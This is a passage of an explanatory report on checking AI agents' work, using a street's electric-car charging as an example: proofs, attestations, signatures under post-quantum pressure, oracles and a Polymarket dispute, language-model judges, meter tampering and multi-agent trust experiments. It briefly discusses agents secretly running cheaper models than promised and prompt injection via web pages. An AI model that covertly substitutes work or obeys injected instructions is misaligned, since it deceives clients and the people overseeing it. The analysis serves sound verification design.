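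Guo estimates that an answer that takes 10 seconds to compute would take about 22 minutes with a proof. This extrapolation is doubtful because the ratio compares two kinds of step within a proof, so multiplying a model's normal running time by it does not give the time needed to prove the answer. Guo also treats 128 as the lowest ratio any engineering could achieve, although the measured ratios start at 110. The supporting theorem establishes how the overhead grows with the length of the numbers, but not the exact multiple.

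Direct measurements are a better guide. The 2024 paper on the zkLLM system reported proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is impressive for cryptography but much too slow for agents that negotiate in seconds, and leading commercial models are thought to be many times larger. Allen and colleagues regard even the newest tools as early-stage infrastructure. They also note that most systems round the model's numbers to make the proof practical, so the proven output may differ from the ordinary model's. An assessor should therefore test the rounded version.

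Long proving times matter less for the street because its scheduler doesn't have to be a language model. A conventional program that spreads the charging of 100 cars over the night does far less arithmetic, so proving its result should take much less time. The proof could also hide each household's departure time from the neighbours.

### Cheaper ways to check a computation

If privacy is not a concern, the households' agents can rerun the scheduler on the same requests and compare the results. For larger computations, Allen and colleagues describe a method in which the provider posts a deposit and a result, and anyone may challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, the provider and the challenger each reveal a fingerprint of their computation at its halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the dispute must lie in the second half; if they differ, it lies in the first. Repeating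 this about 30 times narrows a billion steps to one, which a referee can check directly. Whoever got that step wrong loses the deposit.

The referee does very little computation, but the result is not final until the time for challenges has passed, and challengers need to see the inputs. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, so two honest operators running the same neural network may get different results. Some systems make every machine calculate in the same order, while one called TAO accepts differences within a measured tolerance.

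A still faster method checks a random sample of the network. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier picks one output and traces a path back to the input, checking the arithmetic along the way. This adds only milliseconds and works well against a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model, because a model that gives different answers also tends to have different intermediate values. But Allen and colleagues say security against a provider who fabricates the intermediate values is still an open problem.

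### If today's signatures weaken

Most of these tools depend on signatures, some of which may be weaker than people thought. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It also listed older methods for them to look for, including EdDSA, the family of signatures that includes Ed25519, which Liu and Yu chose.

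The agencies have not said that anyone has broken these methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that attacks have probably broken or seriously weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Ed25519 and another common standard, P-256. The NSA still accepts some larger curves and an older method called RSA as stopgaps, which would make sense if the weakness affected only the smaller curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds this reasoning less convincing because the agency's earlier guidance recommended the same alternatives.

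Garrett sees a further hint in the NSA's tolerance of 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems, even though it is weaker than P-256 by the usual estimates. Browser makers are also acting quickly. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting authorities that certify websites with P-256 keys from 15 March 2027.

The post-quantum replacements look sound so far. Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main post-quantum standards. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed that work and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. The news site The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said Anthropic's results are separate from the undisclosed discoveries.

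These signatures were due for replacement anyway, so a builder doesn't need to know who is right about the smaller curves. In October, before the warning, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan to replace them. A US executive order requires the government's most important systems to switch their signatures by 2031, and a charger installed today may still be in use then.

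Liu and Yu's design allows a different signature method, so changing it is mostly a software update, but older hardware limits the choice. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. RSA is much slower at signing, which is a problem for a busy server but hardly for a meter that signs one reading every half hour. Old chargers could use RSA as a stopgap until someone replaces the chip.

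The other tools may need changes too. Intel built its widely used attestation system on P-256 signatures. Some zero-knowledge proofs use pairing-based cryptography, which is also on the NSA's list, while others depend only on hashes and would be unaffected. Weak signatures also make old evidence less trustworthy, because somebody who works out a firm's private key next year could forge a receipt dated this year. The operator can guard against this by sending hashes of each night's records to an independent party that dates and signs them with a post-quantum method.

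### Do incentives and verification need each other?

Guo claims to prove that neither mechanism design nor verification is sufficient alone. The proof assumes a single-round market in which agents bid for computing tasks and have no reputations to protect. An agent may misstate how good it is at a task, and after winning, it may secretly run a cheaper model that gives worse answers. Guo assumes that without verification, every agent does this on every task.

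Suppose 100 agents bid for 100 tasks worth £1 each, and running the cheap model loses a tenth of each task's value. The clients then lose £10 without verification and almost nothing with it. Guo accepts that this is a worst case, and that the loss shrinks in proportion if only some agents cheat.

The other half of the proof is weaker, because it does not show that adding a mechanism helps. Without a mechanism, the loss from misstated bids is of the order of the number of agents times the chance that each misreports times the value of a task. Using 16%, Guo's figure for the now outdated GPT-4, this comes to £16. With both a mechanism and verification, the detailed calculation gives an upper limit of the same £16, plus a negligible amount. Guo's summary formula gives 16p because it leaves out the number of agents.

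Even if all 100 agents on the street prove that they ran exactly the programs their owners published, programs that minimise each household's own bill will still charge at six unless there is a levy. If households report their own meter readings, a household that charges at six can avoid the levy by reporting nothing.

But the levy needs only a reliable meter, because the operator has to know when each car charged, not which program made the decision. Evidence about the program is worth collecting when people cannot judge the result or would find out too late. For example, a care worker who is refused an evening slot cannot tell whether the scheduler applied its published rule or favoured a friend of the company.

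Incentives can also make verification cheaper. Guo suggests checking a random 30% of tasks, which cuts the cost of checking by 70%, but assumes that agents go on cheating in the rest. A large enough fine for each cheat caught would remove the incentive to cheat on any task. If the cheap model saves an agent 10p per task, a fine of 34p is enough, because a 30% chance of paying it costs the agent 10.2p on average.

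### What a correct proof leaves open

This evidence can show where a message came from or how a program ran, but not that the program is safe. If a scheduler has a fault that switches on every charger at once after a power cut, each run will still come with a valid proof. A commitment to a model's weights also does not show how its developer trained it. Allen and colleagues describe proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of a single answer, and far from practical for leading models.

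The inputs may also be false. A scheduler that invents a bid to raise the winner's price could still prove that it charged the second-highest of the bids it received. Requiring a registered household's signature on every bid would stop the simplest version of this fraud, but a household friendly with the company could still sign a bid it doesn't mean.

A proof also doesn't show that an agent serves its principal. The agent that misjudged when the nurse needs her car could have a registered key, a signed permission and an attestation from a flawless chip. An attacker can also use prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page that an agent reads. The deployer's software will still sign the resulting output, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't protect the transformer that evening.

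This evidence is most useful for showing that other checks apply to the system in use. If an assessor has tested one version of a scheduler, an attestation can show that the same version is running now. For this, the hash must cover the prompt, tools and settings as well as the model, because changing any of these can change how an agent behaves.

| Tool | What it proves | Cost | What one must still trust |
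|---|---|---|---|
| Signature with a registered key | The holder of a household's or firm's key sent this message | Well under a millisecond of computing, plus one identity check | The registry; the owner's care of the key; the signature method |
| Signed permission | The key holder granted this authority | Similar | That the permission reflects what the principal wants |
| Signed receipt with co-signed delegation | Which deployer released an output, and that both firms agreed to the delegation | A few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds; the delegating firm must be online | Both firms' keys; the deployers' software; the registry |
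| Trusted execution environment | A program with this hash produced the output | Up to about 7% slower in tests on language models | The chip maker; whoever has physical access; whoever inspected the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gives this output for this input | Minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model | The proof software and its mathematics; that the commitment is to the right model |
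| Deposit and challenge period | Nobody successfully disputed the result | Little computing unless someone objects, but a delay | That at least one capable party checks, and can see the inputs |
| Random sampling of a model's values | The provider probably did not swap in a different model | Milliseconds | That the provider did not fabricate the values |
| Running the program again | The same inputs give the same result | As much as the original run | That the checker received the real program and inputs |

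## Establishing what happened: the oracle problem

The levy on peak charging depends on whether a particular car drew power at six o'clock. That fact has to come from an oracle, such as a meter, a company or a panel of judges. Signatures and attestations can show that the meter at number 34 sent a reading and that the agreed program processed it, but not that the reading is right.

A smart contract needs an oracle because the computers running a blockchain must each repeat a calculation and get the same result, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Suppose a contract pays the households when their transformer passes 90°C, and each computer looks up the temperature for itself. If one gets 89.9°C and another gets 90.1°C a second later, they disagree about whether to pay. The contract can therefore use only a reading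 that someone has already put on the ledger.

This makes the computers agree, but they may agree on a false reading. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, argues that the problem is more about knowledge than technology. A blockchain can guarantee that nobody altered a figure after it arrived, but not that the figure was true. An ordinary program on the network operator's server can query the meter directly, but it can't guarantee that the reading is true either. Caldarelli expects AI to help by spotting odd readings and comparing sources, but an AI system also depends on the data others give it.

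### Four kinds of oracle

The simplest oracle is a single accountable institution. Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its staff check each result against a source named in advance, such as official statistics, and a committee handles the unclear cases. This is quick, and customers know whom to blame for a mistake. But everyone has to trust one company, and its staff can check only a limited number of markets at once. For the street, the equivalent is the network operator reading its own meters.

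Another approach is to have many independent computers, or nodes, report the same measurement. Chainlink, the largest network of this kind, supplies prices, temperatures and sports scores to smart contracts. Software combines the reports, often by taking the median. If five nodes report the transformer's temperature as 71, 72, 72, 73 and 140°C, the median is 72°C, and an attacker would have to control three nodes to choose the result. This protection disappears if all five nodes use the same thermometer. Caldarelli adds that reporters may collude, and that one person may pose as several.

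UMA, which settles disputes for the prediction market Polymarket, lets anyone post a deposit and propose an answer, which stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. Challengers must also post a deposit. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token submit sealed votes and then reveal them, which takes two to four days, and those who voted for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens. According to Kota, only about 1.5% of proposals draw a challenge, so most questions cost very little to settle. But the penalty rewards voters for predicting how the others will vote, which leads them to the truth only when they expect everyone else to vote for it.

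The newest option is language models, which can read a rule written in ordinary English, search for evidence and answer in seconds. UMA has a bot that does this for about half a cent per question and can reply that it is too early to tell. Kota also describes a test in which researchers at Chainlink Labs gave a language model 1,660 questions that Polymarket had already settled. It was right on 99.7% of the sports questions but 84.3% of the political ones. The researchers did not exclude questions whose answers the model might have seen in training, so these figures may be too high.

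| Oracle | Works well for | Main weakness | Possible use on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single institution | Results with an official source | One party can err or cheat | Nightly meter readings |
| Many nodes | Figures that several sources measure separately | Shared sources; collusion | Transformer load and temperature |
| Assertion and challenge | Clear facts that are rarely in dispute | Voters with a stake; vague rules | Appeals against a bill |
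| Language models | Written evidence in large amounts | Mistakes that several models share | Sorting appeals before a person decides |

### What it costs to buy an answer

Someone who would profit from a false answer may try to pay for one. Designers therefore try to make a false answer cost more to buy than it is worth. UMA's design depends on the tokens needed to control a vote costing more than anyone could gain by misusing them. Chainlink's design is meant to make the bribe needed to corrupt its network grow faster than the nodes' total deposits.

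The cost of an attack is easy to overestimate because the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote. Suppose voters hold 10 million tokens worth £1 each and a simple majority decides. Buying just over half costs at least £5 million. If the scandal then halves the token's price, the attacker loses £2.5 million, so anyone who could win £3 million on a bet by cheating would still profit. Someone who borrowed the tokens would avoid that loss. The same tokens also decide every other dispute, so an attack has to cost more than everything the attacker could win across all of them.

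An attacker can also manipulate what the reporters measure without corrupting the reporters themselves. For example, a large purchase on a small exchange can briefly push up a coin's price, and a contract that reads this price will then lend too much against the coin. Kota cites a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which took more than $400 million in total.

A common defence is to average the price over time. If a coin trades at £10 for 59 minutes and £70 for one minute, the hour's average is £11. But as Caldarelli points out, an outlier is not necessarily wrong. An hourly average of a transformer's load could hide ten minutes of real overload.

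### The bitcoin sale that settled as "no"

None of this helps when people disagree about what the question means. In spring 2026, Polymarket offered a contract on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June, disclosed the sale of 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. The figures covered the period up to 4 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May, almost eight hours before the contract's deadline.

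The crypto investment firm Galaxy (2026) describes what happened next. "Yes" shares, which would pay $1 each if the answer was yes, jumped from about 10 cents to 80 cents. One trader bought roughly 700,000 of them at about 76 cents. At 1 p.m. on 1 June, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the shares fell below one cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed answer of "no", each time with a deposit of about $750, in a market with $301 million of trading. UMA's token holders then voted on the dispute. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power backed "no".

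Those who wanted "yes" argued that the sale only had to happen by the deadline. Under the rule, the contract would settle as "yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by then, and the company's own information was a primary source. Those who wanted "no" argued that the sale also had to be confirmed by the deadline. When the deadline passed, there was no evidence of a sale from the company, the blockchain or the press, so there was no basis for settling the contract as "yes".

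The first reading fits the original text better. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?*, a copy of the rule from early May, has no condition about when the news must arrive. Galaxy reached the same conclusion, although it held "yes" shares and so stood to profit from it. A deadline for evidence is reasonable, since a market can't wait forever, but Polymarket announced this one after people had placed their bets. Contracts in the same series with later deadlines settled as "yes" without a dispute.

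Nobody needed to buy votes to bring this about. Polymarket's notes are officially only guidance, but Galaxy reports that UMA's voters treat them as binding and have never overturned one. One trader quoted by The Block said that voters had to ratify the note even if they found the result ridiculous. So in practice a single company decided the question, as Kalshi would have done, but the two-day vote made it harder to say who was responsible.

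Other disputes give voters more room to favour themselves. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. These findings show a conflict of interest but do not prove that anyone voted dishonestly. According to a report on Webull, one voter told the *Journal* that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to decide, and he defended the practice.

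Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. Those contracts can still involve a lot of money. According to Outlook Money, votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading between them, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. By July, Polymarket also faced a lawsuit alleging that its settlement process is open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026).

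A filing could at least establish when Strategy sold its bitcoin. Two weeks later, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes how the decision was left to anonymous token holders. They could not have learned what the person who wrote the rule meant by "permanent" from more evidence about the agreement.

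Galaxy proposes that markets state at the outset whether the event or its confirmation counts, specify the evidence, and forbid later changes. It would also bar people from voting on contracts in which they hold a position. These rules are sensible for the street too, where a meter may record a car charging on Monday but lose its connection until Wednesday. The agreement should state that the levy depends on when the power flowed, and allow, say, 14 days for late readings. It also needs a rule for readings that never arrive. If the levy stays pending until the reading arrives, a household can avoid it by unplugging its meter's aerial. A fairer rule would bill the household provisionally and refund the money if the reading turns up or an engineer confirms a fault.

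### Three language models as judges

Language models might seem an attractive replacement for voters with conflicts of interest. Kota tested them on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled, covering subjects from elections to song lyrics. For each question, a search engine supplied up to ten web sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. Three models read the same sources, and each gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

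| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a round of debate | 76.11% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 59%. Kota calls the weighted vote's gain over DeepSeek significant, but it amounts to 12 questions, and the published significance tests do not compare the two.

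A majority vote of three judges should be much more accurate than one judge if they make their mistakes independently. If each is right 82.4% of the time, all three would be right in 0.824³, or about 56%, of cases, and exactly two would be right in 3 × 0.824² × 0.176, or 35.8%. The majority would therefore be right about 91.8% of the time, with less than half as many errors as a single judge.

The actual majority vote cut errors by less than a percentage point, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% across all questions. If the errors had been independent, all three models would have been wrong together on six or seven questions. They were wrong together on about 114, which is more than half of the majority vote's mistakes.

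Some of these shared failures came from the evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above about 6,700 before the start of 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models found no report of the rise, took that as a sign that it hadn't happened, and answered "no". A fourth model with the same ten sources would probably have answered "no" too, but looking up the index would have given the correct answer.

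The published counts do not support Kota's explanation that the result after debate was poor because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even on the questions where all three models agreed before debating, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the run without debate. Most of the drop was therefore present before any model had read another's argument, so something else about the debate run must explain it. The experiment shows that debate failed to help, but it is weak evidence that debate does harm.

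Most usefully, the models' agreement helped show which answers to trust. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above 0.91, they were right 97.87% of the time. These conditions covered 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and the rest could go to people. Kota set the threshold at the median confidence for the same questions used to measure accuracy, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

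These were mostly small models. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. Llama-3.3 has 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger but dates from 2024. Today's best models would probably misread less of the evidence and might notice when the crucial figure is missing, but they still couldn't reliably settle a question from documents that don't contain the answer.

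Even 97.87% accuracy is too low for routine billing. For one hundred households billed nightly, about 780 of the 36,500 decisions each year would be wrong. Meter readings should be used for most cases. Language models are better suited to the few that arrive as written accounts, such as a household's appeal that a power cut forced it to charge at six.

### Meters, sensors and locations

Meters also need supporting evidence. Caldarelli gives the example of academic certificates that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signs and places on the Bitcoin ledger. The signature shows that a certificate came from MIT, but not that the graduate passed the exams. People believe the certificate because they trust MIT not to issue false ones.

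A signed meter reading works in the same way, except that the meter is in the home of someone who may want it to be wrong. A household could run a wire around the meter, which would then sign an accurate record of only the power that still passed through it. If the meter's clock ran two hours slow, a car charged at eight o'clock would be recorded as charging at six. And a meter that measures the whole house can't directly show whether 7 kW is going to a car or an electric shower.

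A second source of evidence often resolves such doubts. A shower runs for perhaps ten minutes and a car usually charges for over an hour, so the length of the load helps to tell them apart. If the charger's log records no charging while the house draws an extra 7 kW for an hour, either the log is wrong or something else is using the power. A car charging from an ordinary socket is harder to spot because it draws only 2 or 3 kW, about as much as a portable heater.

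The transformer's meter provides a check on all the households together. Suppose it shows 120 kW at six o'clock while the household meters add up to 109 kW. If the cables normally lose about 3 kW at this load, 8 kW remains unexplained, which is roughly what one hidden charger would draw. The operator still doesn't know whose it is, but portable meters on each branch of the cable could narrow the search. This check works best when most households are waiting, because the load is low. At a load of 600 kW, a 2% measurement error would be 12 kW, enough to hide a charger.

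The transformer's sensors need similar care. If the contract pays households not to draw power from an overheating transformer, someone could warm the thermometer with a lamp and collect the money. The thermometer would measure its own temperature correctly. Comparing the reading with the load would expose the trick, since a lightly loaded transformer should not be getting hot.

Paying residents when the delivery van enters their street depends on knowing where the van is. The firm that would have to pay owns the van's satellite receiver, and can edit its log or feed it a false signal. A roadside device can instead send a random number by radio to a tag in the van and time the signed reply. Radio waves travel 150 metres and back in one microsecond. If the reply takes no longer than that, after subtracting the tag's known processing time, the tag must be within 150 metres.

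This proves that the tag was nearby, but the van's owner would rather the van seemed to be elsewhere, and can leave the tag at the depot. Detecting vans on the street therefore requires something that works without the owner's cooperation, such as a camera that reads number plates. A household trying to prove that it did not charge its car has the same difficulty as an owner trying to prove that a van stayed away. The charger's log can show that the charger was off, but not that the car wasn't plugged in somewhere else.

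### A levy with an imperfect meter

Meters make mistakes in both directions, so the levy has to allow for false bills as well as for breaches that nobody notices. Let *p* be the chance that the meter detects a household that charges at the peak, and *f* the chance that it wrongly bills a household that waits. With a levy of *t*, a household that charges expects to pay *p* × *t*, and one that waits expects to pay *f* × *t*. Charging therefore costs an extra (*p* − *f*) × *t* on average. Since it gains the household 97p before the levy, the levy works only if:

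(*p* − *f*) × *t* > £0.97

A £1.20 levy needs *p* − *f* to be above 81%, while a £5 levy needs only 19.4%.

| Quality of detection | *p* | *f* | Expected extra cost of charging, £1.20 levy | Expected extra cost of charging, £5 levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 99% | 1% | £1.18 (works) | £4.90 (works) |
| Fair | 85% | 5% | £0.96 (fails by a penny) | £4.00 (works) |
| Poor | 40% | 15% | £0.30 (fails) | £1.25 (works) |
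| Useless | 50% | 50% | £0 (fails) | £0 (fails) |

A high levy can therefore make up for a poor meter, provided the meter can distinguish charging from waiting at all, but it also makes each mistake more expensive. With the fair meter, a household that always waits would get about 18 false bills a year, costing £22 under the lower levy and £91 under the higher one. If false bills are spread evenly across the street, each household gets back about as much from its neighbours' false bills as it pays on its own.

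In practice, one faulty meter may produce most of the errors. A household whose meter records peak charging every night would pay £1,825 a year under the £5 levy and receive little back from the other households. It would also have no reason to delay charging, because its bill would be the same either way. No levy can change that, so the operator should check each meter's error rate as well as the street's average.

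The £5 levy is also too high for an accurate meter. A household that values a peak slot at £4 would wait, even though charging would do only £3 of damage. To make households pay for the £2.97 of damage they do to others, the levy should be £2.97 divided by *p* − *f*. This comes to £3.03 with the accurate meter, £3.71 with the fair one and £11.88 with the poor one. At £11.88, a household that always waited would face about £650 a year in false bills, so replacing the meter would be better than raising the levy.

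The calculation so far covers honest errors, but a household may also tamper with its meter. If the meter never records peak charging, the household keeps its 97p a night, or about £354 a year. Raising the levy from £1.20 to £5 doesn't change this gain, because an honest household would avoid either levy by waiting. The care worker, for whom a peak charge is worth £5, would gain more by hiding it. She would save the £1.20 levy on each night shift or, if the levy were £5, gain £4.97 compared with waiting.

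The cost-of-corruption condition therefore also applies to each meter. Tampering has to cost an ordinary household more than £354 a year, counting materials, effort and expected fines. A length of wire costs almost nothing, so most of that cost has to come from fines. If inspectors visit one house in 20 each year and always spot a tampered meter, the fine must exceed £7,080. If the comparison with the transformer's meter raises the chance of catching a cheat to one half, a fine of just over £708 is enough.

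A flaw in the meters' software could be worth far more, because one person could find it and sell it to everybody. If it worked on all 100 meters and only a few households used it, each of those households would gain about £354 a year. If all 100 used it, they would all charge at six again and lose £2 each a night, while the meters showed that everyone had waited.

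## Deciding how far agents should rely on one another

Checking takes time and money. Sending an engineer to inspect a meter after every reading would cost the operator far more than the 97p a household can gain by cheating, but if the operator never checked, it would accept false readings from the household that has run a wire around its meter. How much to check depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what is known about the source.

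### Measuring trust by what an agent pays to check

Asking a language model whether it trusts another agent reveals only what it writes in reply. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, instead measured how much models would pay to check a teammate's work. In Chen's game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins and has three options in each round:

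- pass;
- pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it;
- volunteer a complete password, using endorsed answers that it may not have checked.

If an agent volunteers the correct password, all surviving agents go free and keep their remaining coins. The game eliminates any agent that volunteers a wrong password, or one agent at random if nobody volunteers.

Suppose an agent with four coins is ready to volunteer and doubts only one answer. Checking that answer costs one coin, but if the agent doesn't check and the answer is wrong, it loses all four. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer has more than a one-in-four chance of being wrong. That threshold rises when the danger of spending another round in the room is included.

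Three of the four agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when it was wrong. Nobody told the other agents about its errors, so they had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. Because some models check a lot regardless of their partner, Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. Chen defined trust as how much less the model checked than this copy did.

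| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Memory, reliable teammate | Change | Memory, teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

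The first four models clearly learned to check a reliable teammate less. The small drop for Gemini Flash could be chance. The drop for GPT-5.4-mini is reported as statistically significant in Chen's main results, but its confidence interval in the appendix includes zero, so the drop remains uncertain. Some of the drop in the other models comes from shorter games, because a team that volunteers in the first round has fewer chances to check.

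### What models do after a failure

When the scripted agent failed in the first game and was right afterwards, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a reliable teammate, but less than their copies without memory. Gemini Pro returned to its no-memory level. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a reliable teammate, which doesn't fit Chen's general description that checking stayed well above that level. Failures in games 4 and 5, after trust had formed, did raise Sonnet's checks to 2.87 per game and Opus's to 2.51.

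The models also differed in whom they checked. After the single early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the agent that had failed, up from 7% without memory. Gemini Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%, which is only slightly more than an even split among four puzzles. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, so most of their checks went to teammates that had never been wrong. These two Claude models needed more evidence before they singled out an unreliable teammate. After failures in both of the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at the agent that had failed, and Sonnet aimed 57%.

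Two failures in a row had a more lasting effect than two failures further apart. When the scripted agent failed in games 1 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, Opus aimed 37% of its checks at it and Sonnet 24%, even though the second failure was more recent. Chen suggests this is because the agents carried their memories between games as a written summary, in which two failures in a row are easily summed up as "this agent is unreliable", and the label persists. That is plausible, but Chen did not test it by changing the form of the memory. The pattern is also clearest when the failures come at the start. With failures in games 4 and 5, Opus's share averaged only 27%, although this average includes the three games before anything went wrong.

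This habit could mislead agents on the street. If a broadband fault garbles a charger's log two nights in a row, both bad logs have the same cause, which may be gone by the third night. Two bad logs a month apart may point to a recurring fault, and deserve more attention.

### Why the most suspicious model did worst

Gemini Flash, which never formed trust, earned the fewest coins in all six conditions, and GPT-5.1 earned the most. Flash's caution prevented some mistakes. Chen's figures for the conditions with failures imply that wrong passwords killed about 0.6% of Flash's agents per game, compared with 5% of GPT-5.1's. But about 56% of Flash's agents died because nobody volunteered, versus 11% of GPT-5.1's.

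This result depends heavily on the game's rules. Indecision was the main cause of death for every model, because somebody dies in each round when nobody volunteers. If waiting were harmless, Flash would have done much better. The coin totals also did not come from learning to trust. With a reliable teammate, GPT-5.4-mini earned 3.44 coins per agent, more than either Claude model, because it checked little from the start. Gemini Pro earned 3.79 in that condition, almost matching GPT-5.1's 3.80. After two early failures, however, Gemini Pro earned only 1.92, while Sonnet earned 2.71.

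For each model, Chen ran the reliable-teammate condition only five times and each failure pattern ten times, with 11 games in each of those ten runs. The no-memory figures come from at least 50 separate games per model. The puzzles used one- and two-digit numbers, the scripted agent could not respond to the others, and newer models have overtaken all six. The comparisons between models are therefore weak evidence, while the large drops within the first four models are stronger evidence. The method may be more useful than the scores, since a builder could run the same test on any model before deploying it. Chen also warns against requiring agents to check as much as possible, which is good advice wherever delay does harm, as it would on a street whose scheduler must decide before six o'clock.

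### Scoring a source from physical evidence

Robots, vehicles and chargers can use evidence that agents exchanging only text do not have. Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2025), in *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust*, use the term cy-trust for a measure of how far one machine should rely on another's data. It runs from 0 to 1 and is based on sensors, radio signals, context and past behaviour. For example, a car that receives a report of a clear road can compare it with its own camera and radar. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), an earlier version of the survey, explains that checking identity is not enough, because a vehicle with a valid key may still have a broken sensor or a program that drives dangerously.

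The score can set how much weight each report receives. Suppose five meters on the street report the frequency of the electricity grid, which in Britain should stay close to 50 hertz. Chargers can help to balance the grid by pausing when the frequency is low and drawing more power when it is high. Four meters report 50.00, 50.01, 49.99 and 50.00, and the fifth falsely reports 52.00. The simple average is:

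(50.00 + 50.01 + 49.99 + 50.00 + 52.00) / 5 = 50.40

Chargers that acted on this figure would wrongly conclude that the grid had a large surplus, and might all switch on. But each charger can also measure the frequency at its own socket, which gives it good reason to distrust the fifth meter. If that meter has a weight of 0.05 and the others have a weight of 1, the average becomes:

(200.00 + 0.05 × 52.00) / 4.05 = 50.02

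The median, 50.00, would do slightly better here without any scores. Scores matter more when there are many false reports.

### How many faulty members a group can tolerate

The example assumes that every charger receives the same five readings, but a faulty member may send different messages to different neighbours. This is called a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper proved that when messages carry no signatures, a group can guarantee agreement only if more than two-thirds of its members are reliable. A group of 100 can therefore tolerate at most 33 faulty members. The same limit applies even if the members need to agree only approximately.

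Suppose a group consists of a scheduler and two agents, A and B. The scheduler tells A to wait, but B tells A that the scheduler told B to charge. Either the scheduler sent two different orders or B is lying, and A cannot tell which. A fourth member would give A another report, and A could then follow the majority.

Signatures remove this limit, because B can show A the order that the scheduler signed. If the scheduler signed two conflicting orders, both agents can prove it. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable signatures, the reliable members can agree no matter how many others are faulty. But they agree only on who sent which messages, not on whether the messages are true.

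A second limit applies when members must pass messages through one another. The number of malicious members must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is roughly the number of separate routes between any two members. With four such routes, the group can tolerate only one malicious member. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) proves that physical evidence lets a group agree beyond this limit. The evidence can be noisy, as long as the scores based on it average above one half for honest neighbours and below one half for malicious ones.

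Noisy evidence is enough because agents can collect a lot of it. If each observation identifies a neighbour correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority result from 11 observations is wrong about 8% of the time, and from 21 observations less than 3% of the time. Yemini and colleagues have the agents watch one another before they start averaging. The longer they watch, the less a liar can shift the final value. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)*, avoid this wait by having each agent account for its confidence in its assessment of the others.

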